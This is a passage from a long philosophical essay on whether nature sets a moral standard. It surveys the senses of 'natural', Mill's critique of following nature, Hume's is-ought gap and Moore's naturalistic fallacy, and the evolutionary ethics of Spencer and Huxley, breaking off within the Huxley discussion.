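# Does nature set a standard for human life? Evolution, natural purpose and the appeal to nature in bioethics

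## What "nature" and "natural" can mean

An appeal to nature is an argument that something is good or right because it is natural, or bad or wrong because it is unnatural. Ronald de Sousa (1980), in *Arguments from Nature*, found this reasoning both in Aristotle and in health-food shops that charge extra for organic vegetables. In bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, people apply it to contraception, fertility treatment, genetic modification, ageing and death. Anna Smajdor (2015), in *Naturalness and unnaturalness in contemporary bioethics*, described the field as polarised between many influential bioethicists who reject any role for naturalness in moral evaluation and others who consider it important.

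Some of the disagreement arises because "nature" and "natural" have several meanings. Someone who says that human beings exist to reproduce is talking about what a human being is for. Someone who calls suicide unnatural may mean that few people do it, that it goes against a drive nearly everyone has, or that God forbids it. When people say that doctors should sometimes let nature take its course with a dying patient, "nature" means the illness and what it will do if the doctors don't intervene. These meanings can conflict. A ventilator is natural in that it serves a patient's drive to survive, but unnatural in that it stops the illness from taking its course. Anyone who appeals to nature in this case has to say which meaning counts.

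### Five senses of the word

Helena Siipi's *Dimensions of Naturalness* (2008) collects more than a dozen definitions of "natural" from writing on bioethics and the environment. It sorts them by whether they call a thing natural because of its history, its present properties, or its relation to someone, such as how familiar it is to them. A thing can be natural in one sense but not in another. For example, a perfectly restored ecosystem has the properties of a wild one but exists because of human work. A genetically modified cow that produces medicine in its milk is not natural in any of the three senses.

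Five senses of "natural" matter most in arguments about living and dying. The widest, nature as everything, covers all that exists and happens, including human action. A motorway is natural in this sense, and only the supernatural, if there is any, falls outside it. A narrower sense, nature as the untouched, covers what happens without deliberate human action, so it includes a river but not a canal. Writers disagree about whether naturalness in this sense is a matter of degree. Siipi reports that Bill McKibben treats it as all or nothing and concludes that nature has ended, because human influence has reached every ecosystem on Earth. Conservationists more often rank places as more or less natural.

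"Natural" can also mean normal for a species, either statistically, because most members have the trait, or functionally, because the part works as it should. Tooth decay, for example, is statistically normal among adults but functionally abnormal.

The idea of what a thing is for is close to functional normality. Aristotle held that every living thing has a telos, an end toward which it develops, and that the human end is eudaimonia, or flourishing, which means living and doing well as the kind of creature one is. Modern biologists speak of functions instead, and philosophers have rival theories of what a function is. Siipi doubted that the Aristotelian sense gives much practical guidance. For instance, nobody can say with confidence whether a particular gene transfer moves people toward their telos or away from it.

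For many religious people, what is natural is what God intended, and an unnatural act oversteps a limit that God has set.

"Natural" and "unnatural" also have looser uses. People call things unnatural because they find them strange or disgusting, and may say this of a two-headed calf even though no human caused it. Some writers consider an action more natural the less thought goes into it. Others argue that considered actions are the natural ones, because human beings are rational by nature.

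Siipi warns against equivocation, which is changing a word's meaning partway through an argument. Someone might argue that death is natural and that it is wrong to resist what is natural, so it is wrong to resist death. The first premise is true if "natural" means that death happens without anyone causing it. The second is tempting only if "natural" means something like "intended by God" or "good for us". Even if one sense of "natural" has moral weight, that is no reason to think that another does.

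### How people use the word in public debate

*Ideas about naturalness in public and political debates* (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2015) reports on nine months of research into how people in Britain use the words "natural", "unnatural" and "nature". The researchers read newspapers and online media from the previous five years, parliamentary debates from the previous ten, and reports by campaign groups and scientific organisations from the previous twenty. They sorted uses of the words into four categories: value-laden, value-neutral, borderline, and discussions of the link between naturalness and value. They also reviewed the words' use in marketing, earlier research on public attitudes, and the Council's own past reports. The Council also commissioned a poet and, in autumn 2015, met 25 people with professional experience of public debates about science, and then 13 members of the public.

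From this material the Council drew five accounts of naturalness. They are less definitions than attitudes, ways of connecting the natural with the good or of declining to:

- Neutral or sceptical: there is no strong link between naturalness and value. Disease is natural and bad, and medicine is unnatural and good.
- Wisdom of nature: evolved processes and long-used products deserve trust, and interfering with them carries risks that people understand poorly.
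- Natural purpose: people, animals and plants have natures or functions, and these determine what is good or right for them.
- Disgust and monstrosity: some technologies, such as laboratory-grown meat or animal organs in human bodies, provoke revulsion, and people take the revulsion seriously as a moral signal.
- God and religion: some technologies distort God's creation or go against God's will.

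Appeals to the wisdom of nature and to natural purpose can sound alike, but different evidence would change the minds of the people who make them. Someone who distrusts fertility treatment after the menopause because of unknown risks should be reassured if good long-term studies find no harm, but someone who thinks the menopause marks a proper limit to childbearing may object even if the treatment is safe.

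Remarks about dying can be hard to classify. The Council's examples of natural purpose include a statement from the Christian Medical Fellowship, a doctors' organisation, that life has a "natural end" and that a patient's death need not be anyone's fault. This could be a claim about purpose, but it could equally mean only that people die of illness without anyone causing it.

The publications of scientific organisations contained almost no value-laden uses, whereas those from the press, Parliament and campaign groups contained many. Speakers mostly used "natural" neutrally, as in "natural selection", but often used "unnatural" to condemn. The Council concluded that people often use the words as placeholders for other values and worries, and urged them to state those directly. It did not try to decide which account is correct, and its web page for the project, *(un)natural* (2015), adds that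 people do not necessarily belong to one category. The evidence shows that each attitude exists, but it is much weaker on how common each one is, because a selection of publications and a meeting with 13 people do not amount to a survey.

### Mill's argument against following nature

The classic attack on the appeal to nature is *On Nature* (1874), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill distinguished two meanings of the word. In the first, the nature of fire or water is the sum of its powers and properties, so Nature as a whole is the sum of everything that happens or could happen, together with the causes. In the second, nature is contrasted with art and includes only what takes place without voluntary and intentional human action. Mill denied that moral talk uses "natural" in a third sense, meaning just "as it ought to be". People who recommend following nature believe they are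 giving information about how to act, he argued, and "do what you ought to do" gives none.

He then argued that if nature is everything, the recommendation to follow it is empty, because nobody can act except through the laws of nature, whether they act well or badly. A person crossing a narrow bridge without a parapet conforms to the law of gravitation by falling off, and to the laws of equilibrium by getting across. The walker needs to know which law to use.

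Mill suspected that people confuse the empty advice to follow nature (*naturam sequi*) with the sound advice to study it (*naturam observare*), which means learning the properties of things and acting on that knowledge. Someone who walks into a gunpowder store without thinking about explosions has disregarded a law of nature, even though any explosion they cause conforms to that law. Studying nature helps people get what they already want, but they can't learn from it what to aim at. Knowing how locks work, for example, is as useful to a burglar as to a locksmith.

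If "nature" means what happens without human intervention, Mill thought the advice to follow it both irrational and immoral. It is irrational because people act to change how things would otherwise go. Digging, ploughing, building and wearing clothes all break the rule. Everyone admires bridges, drained marshes and lightning rods, and in doing so admits that nature needed improving. It is immoral because natural events cause, on a vast scale, harms that people are imprisoned for causing, and Mill thought anyone who imitated them would be the wickedest of people. Every living thing dies, often after long suffering. A hurricane or a swarm of locusts can ruin a district, and a small chemical change in an edible root can starve a million people.

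Mill answered two replies. The first is that natural calamities serve good ends that people cannot see. Mill argued that even if they do, nobody thinks human beings would serve good ends by imitating them, so they cannot be a model. He also doubted that anyone consistently believes this reply, since people drain disease-ridden marshes, cure toothache and put up umbrellas without feeling impious. The second reply is that only part of nature, usually instinct, is the model. Mill conceded that most human inclinations must be useful, or the species would have died out. But he thought that people pick whichever parts of nature suit the conclusion they want, and that good character is mostly a victory over instinct. Courage, for example, requires overcoming fear, and no feeling is more natural than fear. He concluded that "conformity to nature has no connection whatever with right and wrong".

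The argument seems right about the two senses it covers. Whether it settles the matter depends on the other senses, and Mill allowed that his distinction was "far from exhausting the ambiguities of the word". An Aristotelian who calls sight natural to human beings means that eyes are for seeing and that people do better with working ones. Neither hurricanes nor surgery count against that claim. A cataract forms without deliberate human action, so a surgeon who removes it interferes with nature in Mill's sense, but the operation also restores what is natural in the Aristotelian sense. The dilemma therefore does not refute claims about what is normal for a species or what a thing is for.

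It does not rule out appeals to God's intentions either, but Mill had a separate argument about those. If God is all-powerful, then everything that happens, including every human act, is what God intended. If God is good but limited in power, people can learn God's intentions only by asking what promotes the general good. This is a serious problem for anyone who infers God's will from the natural world, but a less serious one for a believer who relies on scripture.

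According to De Sousa, defenders of the appeal to nature need another sense of "natural", because neither of Mill's senses can guide action. The new sense must pick out the natural facts that are reasons for preferring one outcome to another, and it is difficult to identify those facts without first deciding what is worth preferring. Aristotle looked to the potentialities that belong to human beings as a kind, which relied on species being fixed. De Sousa thought that Darwin had made this solution hard to accept.

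### Natural selection, fitness and adaptation

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace discovered natural selection independently and published on it in 1858, a year before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Natural selection is a process in which heritable traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells Darwin's example of wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster and catch more prey, so fewer of them starve. They leave more offspring, which inherit the long legs and have the same advantage.

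The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the requirements for evolution by natural selection to three: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to resemble their parents. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, called this perhaps the most commonly cited formulation. Philosophers have since found exceptions, such as populations that meet the conditions but stay the same, but the outline is enough here. The advantage need not be large. If long-legged wolves leave 10 per cent more surviving pups than other wolves, and pups always match their parents, long legs will spread from one wolf in a hundred to half the population within 50 generations.

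The word "selection" comes from a comparison with animal breeding, and it can mislead because natural selection, unlike a breeder, has no plan. Some animals die of hunger, disease or predators before they breed, while others survive to breed. Over many generations, this can turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye. Natural selection therefore explains why living things look designed without assuming that anyone designed them. That removes one reason for believing in a designer, though it does not prove there is none.

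Fitness is an organism's success, or its propensity to succeed, in surviving and reproducing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* stresses that Darwin's explanation depends on what the word means. If the fittest wolves are by definition the ones that leave the most pups, their fitness can't explain why they leave the most pups. That is a reason to prefer the propensity definition, under which a fast, strong wolf killed by lightning in its first year was fit but unlucky. Fitness doesn't mean health or happiness under either definition, so a miserable animal with many surviving young can be fitter than a contented one with none.

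An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised fitness in past environments, but it may do no good now. A strong appetite for sugar probably helped people when sweet food was scarce, and it harms many people today. Selection also does not ensure that a trait is optimal, which Bjørn Hofmann (2017), in *Limits to human enhancement*, reports as one of the standard objections to treating human nature as a norm. Some genes even spread through a population without helping the organisms that carry them to reproduce.

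### Four things a standard might settle

A claim that nature sets a standard is incomplete until it is clear what the standard is for. The standard might determine what is good for a person, what morality permits, what counts as health, or what is prudent when outcomes are uncertain.

What is healthy, what makes someone better off, what is permissible and what is admirable can differ in ordinary cases. Giving a kidney to a stranger does nothing for the donor's health, but most people think it both permissible and admirable. Sterilisation ends a healthy function, but someone who wants no more children may be better off for it. Health is the narrowest of the four and perhaps the one where nature is most plausible as a guide. As Hofmann observes, a doctor who sets a broken leg works from the norm of a well-functioning leg. The doctor doesn't need a view about how the patient ought to live.

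Whether something is a safe bet is a question of evidence. In *Moral Enhancement*, Thomas Douglas (2008) imagined a choice between two drugs that doctors think equally safe and effective, one of them more familiar. Choosing the familiar drug is sensible because researchers have probably studied it more. But a patient who chooses it for this reason cares about the drug's effects, and familiarity is only a sign of them. The Nuffield Council accepted that preferring natural foods and remedies might be a useful rule of thumb in the same way, but noted that natural remedies such as St John's wort have side effects and can interact badly with other medicines.

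People often establish one of these things and then assert another. If infertility is a failure of a bodily function, that may be enough to make it a medical condition, but it does not follow that a childless life is bad or that anyone has a duty to have children.

### The form of an appeal to nature

Written out in full, an appeal to nature runs as follows:

1. This act (or trait, or state of affairs) is natural.
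2. Whatever is natural is good.
3. So this act is good.

The negative version replaces "natural" with "unnatural" and "good" with "bad", and either version can use "right" and "wrong" instead. De Sousa pointed out that the two versions are independent. A person can think breastfeeding is good because it is natural without thinking bottle-feeding is bad.

In practice people tend to state the first and last lines of the argument and leave out the middle one, the bridge premise, which connects a fact about nature to a conclusion about what is good or what people ought to do. The argument needs this premise because, as David Hume observed, statements of fact alone do not yield a statement of what ought to be. G. E. Moore's "naturalistic fallacy", which people often cite alongside Hume's point, was originally a charge against defining "good" as some other property. Some bridge premises are modest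 enough to accept easily. De Sousa's example of a valid argument from nature is that perpetual motion machines are impossible, so nobody should waste time trying to build one. Its only assumption about value is that futile effort is not worth making.

Most appeals need more than that, and Douglas devised a test for them. His case was a pill that gives people better motives, for instance by weakening an impulse toward violence. A critic who objects that the pill is unnatural needs a meaning of "unnatural" that both applies to the pill and gives a reason not to take it. Douglas tried three meanings from Hume. If "unnatural" means supernatural, it plainly doesn't apply, since scientists can study the pill. If it means unusual, it may apply for now, but unfamiliarity, apart from its effects, is no reason to avoid anything. If it means artificial, it certainly applies, but it also applies to every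 other method people deliberately adopt, including moral education.

A critic can narrow the last definition so that only technology counts as unnatural, and narrow it again to exempt the treatment of disease. Douglas replied that the critic has then defined "unnatural" to fit the practices he already dislikes, and still has to explain why being unnatural in this sense makes a practice wrong.

The claim that suicide is unnatural also fails as an objection to suicide under several meanings of the word. If nature is everything, suicide is as natural as any other act. If nature is what humans have not altered, suicide is unnatural, but so is surgery, and few people object to surgery on that ground. If "unnatural" means rare, the bridge premise would make every unusual act wrong, including heroic ones. These problems do not rule out the claim that suicide defeats a purpose or drive whose fulfilment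 is good for human beings, or the claim that it goes against what God intends. The bridge premises for these two claims are not absurd, but each needs an argument, and so does the factual claim that human beings have such a purpose or that God has such an intention.

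## The is–ought gap and the naturalistic fallacy

When someone argues that an act is wrong because it is unnatural, critics often reply that this is the naturalistic fallacy. They may mean that the speaker has moved from statements of fact to a statement about what people ought to do, a move David Hume complained of in 1740. They may mean that the speaker has defined "good" as some other property, the mistake G. E. Moore had in mind when he coined the phrase in 1903. Or they may mean only that the speaker has counted being natural in something's favour. A person can do any of these without doing the others.

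### Hume on "is" and "ought"

Hume's remark is one paragraph at the end of a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* calls it one of the book's most discussed paragraphs. Hume noticed that writers on morality begin with ordinary reasoning, proving that God exists or making observations about human affairs, and then switch without warning from "is" to "ought". He asked them to explain the switch, because he could not see how anyone could deduce an "ought" from premises of an entirely different kind.

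Bernard Baertschi (2011), in *The Argument of Ethical Naturalism*, gives a simple example: every human being desires to be happy, so society ought to promote everyone's happiness. The conclusion contains an "ought" that the premise lacks. Adding the premise that society ought to satisfy human desires makes the argument valid, but also easier to criticise, since some human desires are cruel.

The is–ought gap applies to all factual premises, not only those about nature. Hume's own examples include premises about God, and "people ought to have children" no more follows from "God made people to have children" than from a statement in biology. Hume still allowed facts about human beings into ethics. He thought that moral judgments come from the passions, and he compared virtue and vice to sounds and colours, which on his view exist in the perceiver's mind.

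In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume criticised the appeal to nature separately from the is–ought gap, calling it thoroughly "unphilosophical" to equate virtue with the natural and vice with the unnatural. He considered the three senses of "natural" that Douglas later used to test the objection to his pill, and found none in which virtue is natural and vice is not. This criticism concerns the meaning of "natural", so it would still hold if somebody could derive an "ought" from an "is".

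### Moore's naturalistic fallacy

Moore, a Cambridge philosopher, began *Principia Ethica* (1903) by asking what "good" means. In the first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, he argued that nobody can define it. He took a definition to state the parts that make up a whole. A horse has parts, so people can define "horse", but good is simple, like yellow. A physicist can state which vibrations of light make people see yellow, but those vibrations are not what people see or what "yellow" means.

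Moore accepted that all good things might have some other property in common, and he thought that ethics should try to identify it. The naturalistic fallacy is to suppose that naming this other property defines "good". An orange can be both yellow and sweet without "sweet" meaning "yellow".

Moore illustrated the problem with defining "good" by imagining two philosophers, one who defines it as pleasure and another who defines it as whatever people desire. If the second tries to refute the first by showing that people desire things other than pleasure, the first can accept this psychological finding without changing his mind about what is good. Moore compared the pair to two people who define a triangle as a circle and as a straight line. A proof that straight lines are not circles shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. The two philosophers might reply that they are only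 describing how most people use the word "good", but Moore said that neither would then have given anyone a reason to act.

### The open-question argument

Moore's main argument that "good" has no definition is now known as the open-question argument. Neil Sinclair (2019), in *The Naturalistic Fallacy and the History of Metaethics*, reconstructs it roughly as follows, with N standing for any property that someone proposes as the definition:

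1. If "good" means N, then "Is N good?" is not a significant question.
2. For every natural or metaphysical property N that anyone proposes, "Is N good?" is a significant question.
3. So "good" does not mean any natural or metaphysical property.

Moore added that "good" must either name something simple or mean nothing. Since it plainly means something, he concluded that it names a simple property.

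A significant question, on the usual reading, is one that the meanings of its words leave open. If "good" means "pleasant", for example, anyone who asks whether pleasure is good is asking whether pleasure is pleasant. Moore invited readers to notice what they have in mind when they ask whether pleasure is good, and he was confident that it would not be whether pleasure is pleasant. A person who has enjoyed humiliating a rival can wonder whether that enjoyment was good without doubting that it was pleasant.

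The phrase "more evolved" comes from the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer. In his second chapter, *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore accused Spencer of showing that some conduct is more evolved and then writing as if he had shown it to be better. "Is more evolved conduct better?" is a real question, but it would be as empty as "Is more evolved conduct more evolved?" if "better" meant "more evolved". Moore pointed out that if the Earth gradually cooled, Darwin's theory could explain equally well how a species that people consider far lower than themselves outlived them, and someone could accept that explanation without calling the result an improvement.

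Moore thought a person could believe that more evolved creatures are in fact better without committing the fallacy. But this belief is an ethical judgment, and to defend it a person has to decide which results of evolution are valuable. That decision requires a standard of value from somewhere else. Moore allowed evolutionary theory the more modest role of helping people find out what they can achieve and how.

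Moore made a similar argument about health. If doctors define health as the normal state of an organism, then it is an open question whether health is good, because something abnormal, such as Shakespeare's genius, can be good too. Some books of Moore's time had offered proofs that genius is a kind of disease in order to suggest that people ought not to encourage it. Moore was willing to accept that health is good, but he objected that people confuse two senses of "healthy", one that means normal and one that includes the idea of good. He compared this to concluding that an animal and an Irish joke are the same thing because both are called "bull".

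### Definitions that have nothing to do with biology

The word "naturalistic" poorly describes what Moore was attacking. He counted as natural everything that exists in time, including thoughts and feelings, so he considered a definition of "good" as pleasure just as naturalistic as one taken from biology. He also applied the term to definitions that refer to something beyond nature. In his fourth chapter, "Metaphysical Ethics", he brings the charge against the Stoics, Spinoza and Kant, who in his view described the highest good in terms of a reality that nobody can perceive.

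One example Moore discusses in *Metaphysical Ethics* is the theory that "this ought to be" means "a supernatural authority commands this". On that theory, nobody can ask whether the authority is righteous, because "right" just means "what the authority commands". Moore thought that people can and should ask this. He argued that an authority's commands are morally binding only if it commands what ought to be done anyway.

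A person can therefore commit Moore's fallacy without admiring nature. A hedonist who dislikes the countryside commits it by defining "good" as pleasant, and so does a believer who considers human nature corrupt and defines "good" as what God commands. A person can also praise nature without committing the fallacy. Someone may think wild rivers and unassisted childbirth are good, and regard this as a claim others could intelligibly deny rather than as a definition of "good".

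The loose modern use has some basis in Moore. He wrote in *Naturalistic Ethics* that it is "certainly fallacious" to argue that a thing is good because it is natural, in the common senses of the word. His reason was that people who argue this way assume that what is natural must be good, when this is always an open question. But most of them probably do not rely on a definition. A customer who pays more for a herbal remedy probably believes that natural products are safer and has no view about the meaning of "good".

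### Does the open-question argument work?

William Frankena, an American philosopher who had studied with Moore, objected in 1939 that the charge of fallacy assumes what it is supposed to prove. In Sinclair's account, the objection is to premise 2. If a significant question is one that the meanings of the words don't settle, then premise 2 amounts to the claim that the meaning of "good" doesn't settle whether pleasure is good. A hedonist who thinks that "good" means "pleasant" denies this, so he has no reason to accept premise 2 unless he already accepts the conclusion.

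A defender of Moore can instead count a question as significant when people can't answer it just by reflecting on what they understand by the words. Premise 2 is then plausible, but premise 1 is not, because a correct definition need not be obvious. A child who can pick out circles may wonder whether all the points on a circle are the same distance from its centre. Sinclair prefers to count a question as open if people can easily imagine disputing the answer. By that test, the question whether pleasure is good is certainly open. This counts against the hedonist's definition but doesn't refute it, since people may be attached to a mistaken idea of what "good" means.

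The logician Arthur Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy* (1949), argued that Moore's argument works only against inconsistent naturalists. Prior's example is someone who defines "good" as "conducive to biological survival" and then presents it as an important ethical discovery that only what promotes survival is good. Under that definition, the claim is the trivial one that only what promotes survival promotes survival. A consistent naturalist can admit this and deny that there is any goodness beyond the property he has named. Prior suggested that such a person should stop calling his subject ethics and call it "Biological Strategy". The naturalist can also explain that Moore's questions seem open because people use "good" in several senses, and while they consider one, the others remain at the back of their minds.

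Someone who consistently uses "good" as shorthand for "conducive to survival" can't offer that definition as a reason to survive. If a patient doubts whether a longer life would be worth having, telling her that it would be good in this sense only tells her that it would be longer, which she already knows.

Later naturalists kept their view without defending any definition. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning, since people talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew its chemical composition, but water is H₂O. Similarly, "good" and some term from psychology or biology might differ in meaning and still name a single property. As Sinclair explains, Moore did not consider this possibility because he took a word's meaning to be the thing it refers to, so that any difference in meaning was a difference in the thing. *The Semantic Naturalist Fallacy* reports a consensus that Moore's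 argument does not defeat every kind of moral naturalism, although philosophers still often use it against naturalists who think that moral and non-moral terms are equivalent in meaning.

This reply seems right, but it only shows that goodness could turn out to be a natural property. Chemical evidence showed that water is H2O. Someone who claims that goodness is the same thing as fitness needs evidence too, and it is hard to say what that evidence would look like. There is plenty of evidence against the claim, such as the animal with many surviving young and a miserable life.

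Emotivists such as A. J. Ayer accepted that "good" has no definition but rejected Moore's conclusion that it names a simple property. They held that people who call something good are expressing a feeling about it rather than describing it, and that this is why no description is equivalent to "good".

### Prior's sea captain

Prior is also the source of a well-known attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is". From "he is a sea captain", it seems to follow that he ought to do whatever a sea captain ought to do. Alasdair MacIntyre put the example into print in a 1981 book, attributing it to Prior. In *Function, Fitness, Flourishing*, Paul Bloomfield (2023) adds that MacIntyre told him it came from a conversation with Prior. Prior had explored a similar inference about church officers in a 1960 paper.

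The inference looks valid. Only the conclusion contains "ought", and it is hard to imagine how the conclusion could be false if the man is a sea captain. But the conclusion doesn't specify what he ought to do. To learn that he ought to keep his ship off the rocks, he needs the further premise that sea captains ought to do so. That premise is easy to accept because, as Bloomfield observes, "sea captain" is a functional term. It names a job that has goals, so anyone who understands the job knows roughly what counts as doing it badly.

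However, doing a job well is not always the same as acting morally. A burglar ought to do whatever a burglar ought to do, and by the standards of burglary that means working quietly and leaving no fingerprints, but morally he ought not to burgle at all. The captain's case seems different because most people already believe that someone who takes charge of a ship has a moral duty to the people on board. The captain of a slave ship could meet the standards of his job by delivering the captives, but he would be morally obliged to refuse.

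Prior's inference therefore yields an "ought" that belongs to a role. A further premise must connect the role with what the person ought to do all things considered. The example matters to the appeal to nature because some philosophers think that understanding what a human being is, like understanding what a sea captain is, involves knowing something about what it is to be a good one. Bloomfield, for instance, applies the inference to hearts and parents. A standard for human beings would be harder to escape than a captain's, because nobody can resign from being human, but Prior's example does not show that such a standard exists.

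### How the label changed its meaning

In *The Naturalistic Fallacy Is Modern*, the historian of science Lorraine Daston (2014) traces how Moore's phrase came to stand for Hume's point. By the 1930s, philosophers regularly confused the two. Daston suspects that Moore's use of "fallacy" made them uncomfortable, because a fallacy is normally a bad inference, and Moore was objecting to a false belief about what good is. Hume's point about moving from "is" to "ought" fitted the word better. The pairing was odd, because by Moore's standards Hume himself committed the naturalistic fallacy by deriving moral judgments from the passions. Frankena concluded that the two shared only the belief that ethical matters differ in kind from everything else.

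According to Sinclair, *Principia Ethica* does not mention Hume. Moore came nearest to Hume's point in a sentence of *Metaphysical Ethics* that condemns any inference from what reality is like to what is good in itself. Even so, by the 1960s philosophers commonly used "naturalistic fallacy" to mean deriving an "ought" from an "is", and many who write about evolution and ethics still do. Bernard Williams called the phrase "a spectacular misnomer" in 1985. Julius Kovesi, in *Principia Ethica Re-examined*, thought that Hume's followers had no excuse for claiming Moore's book as their own.

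Outside philosophy, critics usually target the appeal to nature itself. Andrei Moldovan (2018), in *On Appeals to Nature and their Use in the Public Controversy*, found the "fallacy of appeal to nature" on many websites and in popular books on critical thinking, but found no discussion of it in academic work on argumentation. One of his examples is a 2013 interview in which the actor Gwyneth Paltrow recommended sunshine and doubted that anything natural could be bad for you. The existence of natural poisons is enough to show that her doubt was mistaken.

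Daston also argues that the accusation depends on a fairly recent idea of nature as a realm of bare fact, with all values on the human side. In the eighteenth century, those who invoked nature were mostly reformers. The French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 blamed public misfortunes on ignorance of people's natural rights, using nature as a standard by which to condemn existing governments. By the middle of the nineteenth century, conservatives were more likely to cite nature, often to show that reform could not work. Thomas Malthus argued that inevitable natural laws would turn a society of equals back into one of owners and labourers. Daston notes that the strictest arguments of this type need no premise about value. A person may agree that equality would be splendid but maintain that it is impossible, and the way to answer is to check the facts.

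The accusation's recent origin does not make it mistaken, but it is a reason to be careful when applying it to older writers. Aristotle thought that a living thing's nature includes an end, so when he inferred what is good for human beings from what they are, he was not starting from a value-free description and forgetting to add a premise. If he was wrong, his mistake was to think that living things have such ends.

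### Naturalists who know about the gap

Baertschi argues that the charge misses philosophers who take human nature seriously as a source of morality. They know that "everyone desires to be happy" is not enough to establish a moral conclusion, and they can supply the missing premise. If critics ask what justifies that premise, Baertschi replies that every moral theory faces the same question and ends by citing a fact. For example, the reason given for why people ought to help one another may be that God wants it, that they have agreed to, that they feel sympathy, or that they may need help themselves one day. Even Kant, who wanted to keep morality free of natural inclinations, called the moral law a fact of reason. Theories differ over which fact has authority, and Baertschi thinks facts about human nature are as good a candidate as the rest.

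He acknowledges that such a comparison can't show that naturalism is true, only that it is no worse than its rivals. It could also support a different conclusion, that every theory relies on an "ought" it can't derive from facts, as Hume's remark would lead one to expect. "God wants people to help one another" gives people a duty only if they ought to do what God wants, and "they have agreed to" gives them one only if they ought to keep agreements. In either case, it is unfair to single out the naturalist for having an unproved first premise.

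A critic who answers "naturalistic fallacy" has not refuted the person who thinks that menopause marks a proper limit to childbearing and that fertility treatment after it is wrong. That person has not defined "good", so Moore's charge does not apply to her. Hume's does, because she has not explained how a fact about the body leads to a conclusion about what women ought to do. The critic could supply "everything unnatural is bad" as her bridge premise, but Moldovan points out that this is uncharitable, since many people would regard such a premise as plainly false. She may instead believe that human lives go better when people accept the changes that come with age. Her argument is incomplete until she defends that view of a good human life, and once she has, the critic has to show what is wrong with it.

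## Reproductive success as a standard for living

People who say that humans exist to reproduce sometimes mean that evolution made humans for that purpose. Everyone alive descends from an unbroken line of ancestors, and it can seem to follow that a good life is one that continues the line. More generally, the claim is that a life or practice is good insofar as it serves evolution. This is a more definite bridge premise than "whatever is natural is good", because biologists can count offspring.

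The philosopher of biology Michael Ruse (1986) recounts that after Darwin published the *Origin*, growing numbers of people turned from the Bible to evolution for moral guidance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes three projects called "evolutionary ethics". Some writers explain how people came to make moral judgments, though explaining a belief does not justify it. Others use evolution to justify or undermine particular moral claims, and still others draw conclusions about whether any moral claims are true.

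### Spencer on "more evolved" conduct

Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", set out his evolutionary ethics in *The Data of Ethics* (1879). Fieser (2001), in *Evolution and Ethics*, considers it probably the most detailed of the nineteenth century. Spencer defined conduct as acts adjusted to ends, and held that conduct becomes more evolved as the adjustment improves. For example, a microscopic animal swims about at random, so whether it meets food or a predator depends on chance, whereas an elephant finds food from a distance, defends itself with its tusks and brushes off flies with a branch.

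Spencer measured the result as a quantity of life, calculated by multiplying its length by its breadth, where breadth means how much a creature does and undergoes. An oyster may live longer than a cuttlefish, but it does and undergoes much less. He also ranked human societies, placing "savage" peoples below "civilised" ones on evidence such as the quality of their food, clothes and houses.

Conduct can serve a creature's own life, its offspring or its fellows. Spencer regarded conduct as imperfectly evolved when it benefits one creature at another's expense, as when a hawk kills small birds to feed its chicks. In his view, people whose conduct is most evolved live full lives and raise children without preventing others from doing the same, and they also help one another. He thought this would be possible only in permanently peaceful societies. He judged conduct best when it produces the greatest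 total of life in oneself, one's children and other people at once.

Spencer saw that this assumes life is worth living. Pessimists and optimists disagree about whether life brings more pleasure than pain, but he thought both accept that this balance decides whether life is worth living. His final standard is therefore pleasure, and studying evolution helps people find it. He told Mill in a letter that happiness was the ultimate end, and that moral science should work out from the laws of life which kinds of action tend to produce it.

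For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer* classes him as a utilitarian and says Moore wrongly accused him of confusing survival with goodness. Moore's charge in *Naturalistic Ethics* was more guarded. He objected that "more evolved" does not mean "better", but granted that Spencer's main view seemed to be that pleasure is the sole good. He also found a tension in that view, because the greatest totality of life and the greatest pleasure can be different goals. A small amount of intensely pleasant life may contain more pleasure than a large amount of life barely worth living.

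### Why Spencer's theory is not Darwin's

Spencer meant something much broader by evolution than natural selection. He defined it as a change from "incoherent homogeneity" to "coherent heterogeneity", in which simple, uniform things become complex ones with specialised parts that depend on one another. He thought the Earth, societies, languages and art all develop this way. Offer (2021) points out in *Spencer, Herbert (1820–1903)* that many of Spencer's publications came before the *Origin*, and that natural selection led to no major change in the later ones. Spencer also believed that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during life, but the historian Peter Bowler has argued that Darwin believed this too.

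The main difference is that evolution has a direction in Spencer's account. Fieser contrasts Spencer's ascent through stages, which has ethical conduct at the top, with Darwin's unguided process. Spencer's own example of a cod that has to spawn a million eggs for two to reach breeding age shows how much this matters. In terms of natural selection, that cod is as successful a parent as an elephant with two calves that grow up, even though the elephant's conduct is more complex.

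Many people know Spencer as the founder of social Darwinism, the view that societies should let the weak fail. Fieser traces this reputation to an early book, *Social Statics*, in which Spencer opposed public assistance and wrote that if people are not "sufficiently complete to live", "it is best they should die". In later works he argued for a duty to help the sick and the poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the label mistaken, and says that language as harsh as that of *The Man Versus the State* (1884) appears elsewhere in his work only in scattered passages. The lines from *Social Statics* suggest that this understates how harsh he could be, but they do not express the theory of *The Data of Ethics*, which ranks mutual aid highest.

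### Huxley's reply

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley gave the best-known reply to evolutionary ethics in his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics". He accepted that moral feelings had probably evolved, but said that immoral feelings had too, and that the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. Explaining how both kinds of feeling arose gives nobody a new reason to prefer one to the other. Similarly, Huxley argued, scientists may one day explain how the sense of beauty evolved, but the explanation will not make anything more or less beautiful.

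Huxley suspected that the word "fittest" had misled people because it suggests "best". Which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. He said that if the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the survivors might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. Moore used a similar example ten years later.

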